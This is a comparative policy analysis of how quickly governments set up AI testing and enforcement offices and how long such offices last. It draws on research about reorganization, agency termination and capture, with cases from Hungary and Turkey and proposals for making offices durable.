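| Australia | Institute announced, November 2025 | 5 (planned) | At most 12 | Budget settled, staff unclear | None after 12 |
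| Canada | Institute opened, November 2024 | 0 | Unclear | Budget settled, staff unclear | None after 24 |
| United States | Executive order, October 2023 | Under 1 | At most 13 | Not yet | None after 37 |
| Germany | AI Act in force, August 2024 | 24 | Unclear | 43 posts planned | 24 |
| France | Institute announced, January 2025 | 0, as a network | Unclear | No staff of its own | None after 22 |
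| South Korea | Institute opened, November 2024 | 0 | Unclear | Unclear | 14 |
| Brazil | Senate passed AI bill, December 2024 | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | None after 23 |
| European Union | Commission decision, January 2024 | 1 | At most 18 | Not yet | 30 |
| China | Draft rules published, April 2023 | Existing regulator | Unclear | Existing regulator | 3 |

Small differences between rows mean little because the starting points are not comparable. The Canadian and South Korean counts begin when the institutes opened, so they exclude preparation time. The EU's count would rise from 30 months to more than five years if it began with the Commission's proposal for the AI Act in April 2021.

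The UK, Australia, the US, France and the EU each set up an AI testing office in about six months or less, counting from a government announcement or decision. These are the five cases where such a starting date is available, and they include parliamentary, presidential and semi-presidential countries.

Easy reorganization does not seem to lead to early enforcement. Only four of the ten systems have standing enforcement powers. The EU, South Korea and China each decided separately to create them, while Germany's come from EU law. Many institutions and governments had to agree in the EU, but hardly anyone outside the Party had to in China. South Korea needs a law even to create a ministry.

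The powers also differ in what they cover. China was the fastest in the table, but its power is the least relevant to dangerous capabilities because the internet regulator mainly checks political content. The American row covers only the testing centre, not the Commerce Department's export controls.

### What predicts reorganization in general

Ten cases are too few for statistics, but political scientists have studied ordinary reorganizations in much larger numbers.

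Davis, Weller and colleagues (1999), in *What drives machinery of government change?*, tracked how functions moved between departments in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom from 1950 to 1997. They found sharp changes in Australia and Canada and more gradual adjustment in Britain. The governing party had little to do with reorganization in Canada and Britain, but elections and new prime ministers had stronger links with it in all three countries. Each country also alternated between many specialist departments and fewer, broader ones. All three have Westminster systems, so the study cannot compare constitutional types, but it does show that governments with similar legal freedom to reorganize use it differently.

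Sieberer and colleagues have the most detailed numbers. They modelled how long each of 327 successive arrangements of ministries lasted and how political events changed the rate at which governments replaced them. Their coefficients imply the following:

- A change in the governing parties multiplies the rate of reorganization by between six and seven.
- A new prime minister multiplies it by about seven if the last reorganization was a month ago, but only by about 1.6 if it was a year ago.
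- An election multiplies it by about fourteen after a month and by three after a year.
- Coalitions reorganize at a rate about a third higher than single-party governments.

These effects are separate, and a new government often brings several at once. The left-right distance between the old and new cabinets added little once the model included the change of parties.

Ideology matters more inside ministries. Fleischer and colleagues (2022), in *The politics of government reorganization in Western Europe*, studied Germany, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom from 1980 to 2013. Larger ideological shifts between cabinets and a unit's closeness to political leaders both predicted structural change. Conservative governments were no more likely to reorganize than others. Fleischer, Bezes and Yesilkagit (2023), in *Political time in public bureaucracies*, followed more than 17,000 units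 inside the ministries of Germany, France, the Netherlands and Norway over the same years. The cabinet's ideological turnover and extremism were the strongest predictors of how long a unit lasted. In most of their models, polarized parliaments and new prime ministers without experience of office were also associated with shorter-lived units.

The two sets of results are probably compatible. Parties bargain over ministries when they form a government, so a change of parties matters most for ministries, while the units inside a ministry follow its policy. Most AI testing offices are units inside a department, so the studies by Fleischer and her co-authors are the closer comparison.

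None of this research shows how quickly a government can build AI oversight. It records when an arrangement changed, but not how soon the replacement worked. The data end by 2015, include no presidential countries, and cover ministries and their units, from which we can rarely learn anything about new powers over companies.

The pattern fits the AI ministries. Andy Burnham broke up Britain's technology department within days of taking office, and Friedrich Merz created Germany's digital ministry on his first day as chancellor. The pattern fits the testing offices less well. Sunak had been prime minister for six months when he announced his taskforce, and Joe Biden was in his third year as president when the United States set up its testing office.

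The timing of international summits better explains when the testing offices appeared. The British and American institutes appeared in the week of the Bletchley Park summit, France announced its institute ten days before hosting the Paris summit, and China's association appeared at the Paris summit. Leaders want something to announce by the time of a summit, and they can announce an office without legal powers on their own.

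### Other explanations of speed

A legislative majority is neither necessary nor sufficient for passing AI legislation. Labour has a large majority in Britain but has not produced an AI bill, while South Korea passed its AI Basic Act after the Assembly had suspended the president from office, because the parties agreed on it. A majority does help a government that has already decided to legislate, which is partly why Germany gave its authorities their powers under the AI Act before France did.

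A crisis speeds up decisions more reliably than it speeds up the creation of new powers. West Germany after Chernobyl and Australia after the Medicare breach both made their main decisions within about two months, but new powers took longer in West Germany and are still pending in Australia. Slower-moving problems have a weaker effect. In the model by Sieberer and colleagues, each percentage-point rise in unemployment over a year increased the rate of reorganization by about a fifth, far less than an election did.

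Hiring probably matters most for the quality of early work. The AI Security Institute's senior staff have included former team leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The institute may have attracted them partly because it can pay more than normal civil service rates, but its large budget, early start and access to unreleased models would also attract such people. The American centre employs well-regarded researchers on a far smaller budget, so budget and pay cannot be the whole explanation.

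Management posts are easier to fill than technical ones. Burnham's government had named Ollie Ilott to lead its new AI Taskforce by 10 August, less than three weeks after announcing it, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). A director general can move from one part of the civil service to another, but someone who can test whether a model can plan a cyberattack usually has to come from a company or a university.

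An existing regulator can start enforcing AI rules sooner than a new one because it already has inspectors, lawyers and procedures for penalties. China's internet regulator turned draft rules for generative AI into final ones in only three months. But an existing regulator also keeps its old priorities, which in China's case meant controlling information. Elsewhere the advantage was small. Germany and Spain both had existing regulators but still missed the EU's deadline.

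Having AI companies nearby seems to help a government get access to their models but make it harder to enforce rules on them. Britain and the United States are home to leading developers or their offices, and both secured early agreements to test unreleased models, but neither has a regulator for those models. The EU, where few of the leading developers are based, has the strongest powers. One reason may be that host governments fear losing investment and face lobbying from the companies at home, while other governments have less to lose from strict rules. China is an exception because it has leading developers and regulates them closely, though mainly for political control.

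### Whether constitutional type still explains anything

Ten cases are too few to separate these explanations statistically, because five factors that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways. Several of the cases also influenced one another. Germany and France were carrying out the same EU law, and Australia and Canada could copy Britain's institute.

By late November 2026, the United Kingdom's government had apparently not introduced a bill to create enforcement powers, and Australia's government had not introduced one either. Both attempts therefore stopped before constitutional obstacles, such as a second chamber or a hostile committee, could delay them.

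Governments may hold back bills they expect to lose, so a veto can have an effect even when nobody uses it. This could explain some American reluctance, and the Australian Senate may already be shaping what the government there proposes. It doesn't explain Britain well, because the British government could pass a bill if it chose to.

In the United States, Brazil and Canada, by contrast, supporters introduced bills that stalled in the legislature. Such delays are less likely where a government has a secure majority and controls the parliamentary timetable, as in Britain. An American president does not control Congress's timetable, even when his party has a majority in both houses.

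Constitutional type explains very little about how fast a government can open an AI testing office. It explains more about how long a government must wait for enforcement powers once it wants them. Separating the president from the legislature is a disadvantage here, but it only delays those powers, and the length of the delay is uncertain. The EU needed the agreement of the Parliament and a large majority of national governments and took more than three years to pass its AI Act, but it ended up with stronger powers over frontier developers than any of the other nine systems.

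Whether an office lasts is a separate question, on which the need for a statute may matter more.

### What repeated restructuring does to performance

Critics of reorganization object to its effect on staff as well as the time it takes. If a government reorganizes often, staff never recover from one change before the next begins.

A reorganization can disrupt work before it takes effect. *Structural change and public service performance* (Andrews and Boyne, 2012) examined English county councils before some of them reorganized, and found that performance fell in those awaiting the change, after allowing for factors such as local prosperity and the range of services that residents needed. An AI office's performance could fall in the same way in the weeks between the announcement of a reorganization and the decision about which team goes where.

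The best evidence on repeated change comes from Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. In *More reforms, less innovation?* (2017), Wynen, Verhoest and Kleizen studied 45 public organizations. They gave each past reform a strength of 1, 2 or 3, divided it by the number of years since the reform, squared the result and added up the scores for each organization. A major reform, with a strength of 3, counts as (3/2)² = 2.25 after two years but only (3/10)² = 0.09 after ten. They then divided each organization's total by the average total.

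The chief executives rated how well innovation, risk-taking, willingness to experiment and creativity described their organizations. Organizations with more severe and recent reforms scored lower. The result held when the researchers marked down organizations that claimed to be innovative but made little use of techniques such as customer surveys and quality standards.

*Repetitive reform*, a later study by Wynen, Verhoest and colleagues, used staff absences rather than managers' opinions. It compared the reform histories of 34 Flemish organizations with absences between 2012 and 2016. Absences rose significantly when organizations went through major reforms in quick succession. The researchers' explanation is that people who feel threatened become more cautious, while their managers make more decisions themselves. They cite similar results from Australia and Norway, including "defensive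 silence", where employees withhold information or concerns for fear of the consequences.

That last effect would be especially harmful in an office that must report unwelcome facts about AI models. In *Structural reform histories and perceptions of organizational autonomy*, Kleizen, Verhoest and Wynen asked whether frequent restructuring makes senior managers feel less free to set policy, and the group's later summary reports that it does. According to *Keeping a watchful eye in times of turmoil?* (2020), by Wynen, Kleizen and colleagues, repeated restructuring also leads agencies to pay more attention to political signals. A testing office that pays more attention to ministers may still measure a model correctly, but it might hesitate to publish the result.

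These studies do not prove that reorganization caused the problems. Governments may reorganize troubled bodies more often, and 45 organizations in one region are a small sample. The Flemish bodies also differ from a new laboratory whose researchers expect change. But the absence records, the managers' answers and the English councils' results are consistent even though they come from different methods, so the objection should be taken seriously.

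Reorganizing departments can also lead staff to leave, which matters more when their skills are scarce. After Britain merged its Foreign Office and development department in 2020, annual turnover in one senior grade rose from 5.3% in 2019–20 to 10.4% in 2022–23, and among the most senior civil servants from 7.6% to 11.7%, according to National Audit Office figures reported by Dunton (2025). The pandemic and a strong job market may explain part of the increase. While development specialists could easily find work at charities, according to the head of a civil service union, AI specialists have better-paid alternatives.

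The merger also left staff with computer problems that hampered Britain's response to the fall of Kabul in 2021 and to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Similarly, if a government reorganizes its AI office after each scare, the next one could come before the reorganization is finished.

Estimates of the cost of the lost work are rougher. The Institute for Government assumed that a fifth of a department's staff lose a fifth of their productivity for ten months, or 4% of the department's work over that period. Its summary adds the resulting £34 million to the direct costs, but *IfG reveals £15m cost of setting up new departments* (Johnstone, 2019) treats £34 million as the total, which would make the lost work worth only £19 million. Neither figure measures the effect of losing a few people whom an AI office cannot replace.

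Disruption depends on how a government reorganizes as well as how often. AISI changed departments in July 2026 but moved as one team and kept its work. The American centre stayed in the same department but was disrupted more, because it lost one director after another. The Flemish index covers only changes in structure, so it would not count those departures.

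## How long new bodies last, and how reorganization can entrench executive power

A government that can create an AI office by its own decision can usually close it the same way, as Andy Burnham closed Britain's technology department. It may also be able to replace a watchdog that has embarrassed it, or take control of the body meant to check it. A statute can make such changes harder, but one that fixes an office's design too early may keep the office doing the wrong work for years.

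### Moe and Caldwell's argument

In 1994 the political scientists Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell argued that presidential and parliamentary systems produce different kinds of agency. As Konstant (2025) explains in *Controlling Administrative Power Under Systems of Separation of Powers*, they reasoned that people who have just won power want an agency that works well, usually one with a simple structure and wide discretion. They seldom get such an agency in a presidential system like that of the United States.

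Because the winners expect to lose power eventually, they protect the agency from their successors by writing its agenda, deadlines and staffing rules into the statute. They also need votes from opponents, who prefer a weak agency and ask for restrictions in return. Even supporters fear that officials will stop following instructions, so they limit the agency's discretion. Presidents want agencies they can direct, and legislators respond by making them more independent. The resulting agency is hard to abolish, but its own rules hamper its work.

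In a Westminster system, a majority party can create the agency it wants, but the next majority can abolish it just as easily, so detailed legal protections would achieve little. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, notes that Moe and Caldwell expected politicians there to protect policies instead by delivering the benefits early, spreading them widely, and organizing the recipients so that a successor would lose political support by withdrawing them. AISI's supporters could do something similar by getting more departments, allied governments and AI companies to rely on its tests.

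The American testing centre, CAISI, does not fit the prediction. The United States separates powers, but no statute establishes CAISI, so a president can change it about as freely as a British prime minister can change AISI. For a small office, the legal form may matter more than the constitutional system.

### How long American agencies last

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) compared the agencies inside American executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Only 27 of the 1923 agencies, about 15%, had disappeared. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) pointed out that this method missed many short-lived agencies. For example, an agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950 existed in neither year. Kaufman also left out agencies outside the executive departments.

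Lewis instead used the government's official manual to list every agency created between 1946 and 1997, apart from advisory commissions, research institutions and a few other kinds. Of the 426 agencies on his list, 251 (59%) had been terminated by the end of 1997, although his article prints 62%. He counted an agency as terminated if the government eliminated it, or if its name, location and functions all changed. Renaming an agency or moving it whole did not count. By this definition, AISI survived its move to the Cabinet Office and CAISSI survived being renamed twice, but DSIT would count as terminated in July 2026.

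Abolishing an agency seldom ends its work. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it created the Surface Transportation Board to carry out the commission's remaining functions.

Lewis found that, in any given year, an agency was about 67% more likely to disappear if the president came from a different party than the president in office when it began. The risk of disappearing was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress, and it more than tripled when one party's full control gave way to the other's. Agencies created by statute faced about half the annual risk of those the executive had created alone, though Kaufman had found no difference between the two.

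In his 2004 article, Lewis tested other design features that insulate an agency from the government of the day. His coefficients imply the following effects on how long a typical agency lasts, if its other features stay the same.

| Feature | Expected lifetime multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Outside the president's normal budget review | 4.1 |
| Members must come from more than one party | 3.2 |
| Regulatory function | 2.6 |
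| Created by statute | 1.6 |
| Fixed terms for leaders | 1.5 |
| Governed by a board or commission | 0.5 |
| Set up as temporary | 0.2 |

The effect of fixed terms is the least certain of these. A commission without other protection lasts about half as long as an agency under a single head, and fixed terms only partly make up for this. But a commission with both fixed terms and members from more than one party lasts about two and a half times as long as an unprotected agency with one head.

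Lewis thinks insulated agencies last partly because Congress likes what they do. The views of Congress's median member change more slowly than those of successive presidents, so an agency insulated from the president tends to stay closer to what Congress wants. Lewis assumed this rather than measuring it, because nobody has a common measure of agencies' policies. But he has indirect evidence, because agencies with fixed terms and party-balance rules lasted longer even though those features don't make an agency legally harder to abolish.

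We should be cautious about applying these numbers to AI. Lewis left out research institutions and offices too small to appear in the manual, and an AI testing centre resembles both. His data also come from a period when fixed terms protected the heads of independent regulators from dismissal, a protection that mostly ended after *Trump v. Slaughter*. And the data record only whether an agency existed, so one that had lost most of its staff would still count as a survivor.

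### Testing the argument in parliamentary systems

Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, found that British public bodies were at practically no greater risk of abolition when the current government stood further, on a left-right scale, from the one that had founded them. Moe and Caldwell's argument implies that these bodies should be in particular danger when the other party takes power, and Greasley and Hanretty had also expected a large effect. They studied 723 bodies that worked at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008. A typical increase in distance from the founding government changed the annual risk by about 0.1%, with a margin of error from an 11% fall to a 12% rise.

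They suggest several reasons. British governments may not design bodies to favour their own party, so their successors have less reason to abolish them. Each party may hold back because the other could retaliate later. Or the bodies may adapt to a new government, so it has no need to close them. The last reason would be bad for oversight, because a testing office could survive by telling ministers what they want to hear.

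Greasley and Hanretty partly acknowledge a weakness in this result. The period they studied includes long stretches of rule by one party and only one change of governing party, in 1997. More frequent changes might produce a different pattern.

British bodies disappeared faster than American ones overall. Dividing terminations by the bodies' combined years of existence gives 7.4% a year for Greasley and Hanretty's sample and 3.9% for Lewis's. But almost half of the British total consists of advisory committees, which are easy to close and which Lewis excluded. Greasley and Hanretty also counted some renamed bodies as terminated, so the real gap is probably smaller.

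*The Politics of Agency Death*, a second British study, by James, Petrovsky and colleagues, reached a different conclusion about politics. It examined executive agencies, which carry out tasks for departments and have less independence from ministers, between 1989 and 2012. Ministers tended to terminate agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that received heavy media attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to be terminated than those that met them, and the replacements performed no better.

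AISI has more in common with these executive agencies than with an arm's-length regulator, so the second study is the better guide to its prospects. It implies that good work alone will not save AISI. Greasley and Hanretty do offer a reason to give it regulatory powers, because regulators faced about half the annual risk of bodies that represented consumers or other groups. Expert bodies faced about a quarter less risk than those representative bodies, though that result is less certain.

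*Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) compares twelve studies from several countries. Political turnover shortened organizations' lives in six of the eight studies that tested it. A basis in law lengthened them in three of the six studies that tested it and made no clear difference in the others. The studies disagree partly because some researchers count a new name as the end of an organization, while others count only complete closure. An Irish study with the strictest definition found the lowest annual rate of termination, well below the American rate, although Ireland has a parliamentary system.

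Moe and Caldwell are therefore right that the executive can easily undo what it easily created, but they seem to have overestimated how often a new majority in a parliamentary system would want to. None of these studies tests their other claim, that the protected American agencies work less well.

### Hungary's data protection commissioner

A government can also use reorganization to remove a particular official. In 2008 Hungary's parliament elected András Jóri as data protection commissioner for six years. He conducted prominent investigations into the government's handling of data, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *The EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal*. In July 2011 parliament adopted a data protection law that the government had proposed. The law abolished Jóri's office at the end of the year and gave its work to a new authority under a different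 head. The government did not have to accuse him of misconduct or meet the legal conditions for dismissing him.

In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the European Court of Justice accepted that a country may reorganize its data protection authority. But EU law requires the authority to be completely independent, so the country must let the authority's head serve the full term unless the existing rules on dismissal apply. The judges reasoned that the mere threat of losing the post early might lead an official to comply with the government's wishes in advance.

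The Court ruled on 8 April 2014, more than two years after the office closed. It refused to limit the judgment's effect in time, and Privacy Laws & Business concluded that Hungary should reinstate Jóri. His term would have ended in 2014 anyway, so even prompt reinstatement would have given him only a few more months in office.

The case gives some protection to data protection authorities that now supervise AI in EU countries. How far it protects other AI authorities is less clear, because the AI Act describes their independence in different words. Outside the EU, a commissioner in Jóri's position would have to rely on domestic courts. South Korea's ruling party used the same method in 2025, removing the chair of the communications commission by replacing the commission.

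### Turkey's presidential decrees

Turkey changed its whole system of government through a constitutional amendment that voters approved in April 2017. The amendment abolished the post of prime minister and made the president head of the executive. Under Article 106, the president creates and abolishes ministries by decree and sets their functions, powers and internal organization. The president also appoints and dismisses ministers and vice-presidents without parliament's approval.

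Supporters presented the change as a way to make government more stable. GlobaLex's *Constitutional Amendments of 2017* objects that Turkey had no such instability to fix. Officials also emphasized that decrees cannot regulate certain human rights or any subject that the constitution reserves for ordinary law. By their count, 82 provisions reserve subjects in this way. These limits protect citizens from some decrees, but they don't restrict the president's control over the ministries.

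The Venice Commission, which advises European countries on constitutional law, warned before the vote that Turkey risked a "personal regime". Its *Turkey* (2017) calls the amendments a "dangerous step backwards" because they removed necessary checks and balances.

The power to create ministries by decree did not justify that warning by itself, since France and Australia also let the executive redesign ministries without a vote in parliament. But an Australian prime minister loses office if the lower house withdraws its support, while Turkey's president serves a fixed term and no longer depends on parliament's confidence. Taking back the power over ministries would require another constitutional amendment, which needs the support of at least three fifths of the members of parliament. A president whose party holds well over two fifths of the seats can therefore block it.

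An AI regulator inside a Turkish ministry would have little protection, because the president could reorganize the ministry and replace its minister in a day. The same powers could help a president who wanted strong oversight, but companies and the public would have no reason to expect that oversight to continue if it became inconvenient for the president.

### When reorganization becomes capture

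Voters elect governments to change policy, so governments have to steer their officials. Casey's *Political Executive Control of the Administrative State* distinguishes ordinary steering from capture. In ordinary steering, a government pushes the administration towards its goals, sometimes hard, but civil servants can still challenge it. Capture greatly reduces their independence and their ability to obstruct an unlawful or reckless policy. Casey finds the legal and political tools for capture in both parliamentary and presidential systems.

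Konstant also thinks the two systems have converged. An American president should in principle share control of the administration with Congress, but in practice presidents have gained control by redesigning agencies, choosing and removing their leaders, managing their budgets and centralizing their decisions. He adds that courts can encourage this by deciding cases as narrowly as possible, because a president then risks little by making a bold claim. The Supreme Court's interim orders of July 2025 are a plausible example, since they let agencies proceed with layoffs while the main legal question stayed open.

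Capture is not always permanent. In *The illiberal transformation of government bureaucracies*, Boda and Hajnal (2025) analyse such changes over time and argue that they do not run in one direction towards a stable end. A later government may restore an agency's independence, but it will find it harder to bring back the people who left or make up for the investigations that nobody carried out.

AI adds a problem because the government also uses it. Britain's Cabinet Office now contains AISI and leads the civil service's use of AI. If AISI found a dangerous flaw in a model that departments had already adopted, it would have to report it to the office responsible for adopting the model. In the United States, CAISSI officials reportedly answer informally to the White House, which has stronger reasons to examine the companies' models than its own use of them.

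The conflict becomes more serious as AI takes over work that officials now do. A minister who wants to misuse tax records needs staff who will cooperate, and some of them may refuse, resign or tell a journalist. If software does the work, the minister needs only the few people who control it. Those people could also alter a model to favour the government, and outsiders would struggle to notice. Technical testers might be the only people able to find out, but if they worked for the head of government, they would be investigating their own employer.

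There is no public evidence that AISI has faced this situation. Its position near the prime minister also has a clear benefit, as his quick response to its letter in November 2026 showed. A government could keep that benefit by leaving tests of companies' models with the central office and having another body check the state's own use of AI. Britain's National Audit Office and the American Government Accountability Office already answer to their legislatures. Both could borrow or hire specialists without waiting for a new agency, though neither could stop a department from using a model. Germany's independent chamber separates the two roles only partly, because its members also run the agency that houses it.

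### Designs that harden too early

An oversight body's durability can also be a problem if its design becomes outdated. The Commission's proposal for the EU AI Act in April 2021 had no specific rules for general-purpose models, because it treated AI mainly as products with particular uses. ChatGPT appeared the next year, and negotiators had to add separate rules for the models behind such products. If the EU had passed the original proposal quickly, the AI Office might have begun without its most important powers.

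The numbers in a law go out of date fastest. The EU and South Korea both identify the most advanced models by how much computation was used to train them. As developers learn to train capable models with less computation, a fixed threshold will miss some dangerous ones. Both systems let the executive adjust the threshold without new legislation, which is better than fixing it permanently in the statute.

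The American bill to give CAISSI a statute has the opposite fault, because it would write a hiring limit and an annual funding amount into law. Congress could amend either provision, but only through the same slow procedure that has kept the centre without a statute since 2023. Moe and Caldwell predicted that the bargaining needed to pass a law would produce restrictions that later hamper the agency.

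Early insulation may also put a new body's survival at risk. A study by Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, included in the review by Kuipers and colleagues, followed American organizations from the New Deal of the 1930s. Insulation from the president made them more likely to disappear in their first six years but protected them later. This may be because a young organization needs a powerful supporter until it has proved its value. The finding comes from one unusual period, but it is a reason to keep a new AI office close to government for a time before making it independent.

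Legislators can usually still change a locked-in provision, as the EU did when it quickly amended the AI Act with a deadline approaching. Without a deadline, an outdated provision can remain in force because legislators have more urgent work.

### Legislating after the office has started

The simplest way to combine speed with durability is to open an office by executive decision and confirm it in a statute later. Canada does this with departments, and South Korea did it with its AI safety institute. The office can open without waiting for legislation, and by the time legislators vote, they know what it does well and which powers it lacks.

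Legislation left to a second step may never pass, and neither AISI nor CAISI has reached that step yet. A government could promise a date for the bill, but nothing would enforce the promise. Brazil's provisional measures force a decision because they lapse unless Congress approves them by a deadline, although the uncertainty makes recruiting harder.

The confirming act should be short. It needs to establish the office, its main duties and its independence, but can leave test methods, technical thresholds and internal structure to rules that the office or a minister can change. In Britain, a later majority could still repeal the act, but the repeal would have to be public and would take months.

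### Sunset and review clauses

A sunset clause ends a body or power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. It can make a law faster to pass, because opponents are accepting something temporary, but the legislature may later let the body or power lapse. Congress, for example, never renewed American presidents' authority to submit reorganization plans after it expired. In Lewis's data, agencies set up as temporary lasted about a fifth as long as others, though many of them simply finished a limited task.

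A sunset clause suits an emergency power, such as a minister's authority to suspend a model after an accident. It would work badly for a testing office, because staff would start to leave as the expiry date approached and opponents could close the office by doing nothing.

A review clause, like the one in Germany's AI law, is safer because the body keeps operating during the review. Reviews take no time at the start and perhaps a few weeks of senior staff time later. AI changes fast enough that they can still come too late, so a statute could also require a review after any serious AI incident. The government would not have to accept the findings, but requiring it to answer them in the legislature would make them harder to ignore.

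### Fixed terms and longer budgets

Writing a fixed term into an appointment takes almost no time. It may cause delays later if the head performs badly, or if the legislature must approve a successor and refuses. Hungary's example suggests adding a rule that the head of a replaced body leads the new one until the original term ends. A government would then gain nothing by reorganizing a body merely to remove its head.

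This protection was already modest in the United States before *Slaughter* largely removed it. Presidents took about two years on average to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board through ordinary appointments, according to research that Lewis cites.

Independent funding may protect an office better. James and colleagues found that British agencies that relied less on government appropriations had some protection from termination. The largest effect in the table of American agencies also concerns budgets, although that group includes government corporations and bodies that belong to Congress or the courts.

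A multi-year settlement need not delay an AI office, since AISI started work long before it got one. A minister can still change a multi-year spending plan, but cutting it quietly is harder than making a small allocation in the next annual budget. Charging fees to AI companies, as the EU's anti-money-laundering authority will charge banks, would make an office's funding more secure. The fees would usually require a statute, and an office that depended on four or five companies for them might hesitate to offend those companies. A legislature that stops deciding an office's funding each year also loses an easy way to correct the office if it is failing.

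### Making closure and silence harder

A law could require the legislature to approve any decision to abolish an AI office. If this requirement were part of the act confirming the office, it would not slow the office's creation much. It would slow later reorganizations, including useful ones, so it should not apply when a government moves the office with its staff, money and duties intact. With that exemption, Burnham could still have brought AISI into the Cabinet Office as quickly as he did.

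Legislative approval is a weak protection when the government controls the legislature. Hungary's parliament passed the law that ended Jóri's office. The governing parties held two thirds of the seats, so even a rule requiring a two-thirds majority would not have saved him. In Britain, the main benefit of requiring approval would be a public debate before the closure instead of a committee hearing after it.

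The rule would also need to cover large cuts, because a government can remove most of an agency's staff without abolishing it, as happened to USAID. A clause like the one that protects FEMA could bar a government from cutting an AI office's technical staff by more than, say, a quarter in a year without a vote. The clause would need an exception for staff who resign, since a law can't make them stay.

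A duty to publish causes the least delay of all these remedies. A minister can adopt one as policy immediately, and a statute can later stop a successor from dropping it. Each report might take a few extra weeks to check, because a detailed account of how a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon would be dangerous. The office could publish its general conclusions and give the details to a legislative committee in private. It could also list every model it had tested, with dates, so that outsiders would notice if the reports stopped.

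James and colleagues found that ministers tended to end their predecessors' agencies, especially when media attention was high. An office that publishes unwelcome findings may therefore shorten its own life, which is a reason to combine the duty to publish with some protection against closure. An office that stayed open by keeping its findings private would be of little use to anyone outside the government.
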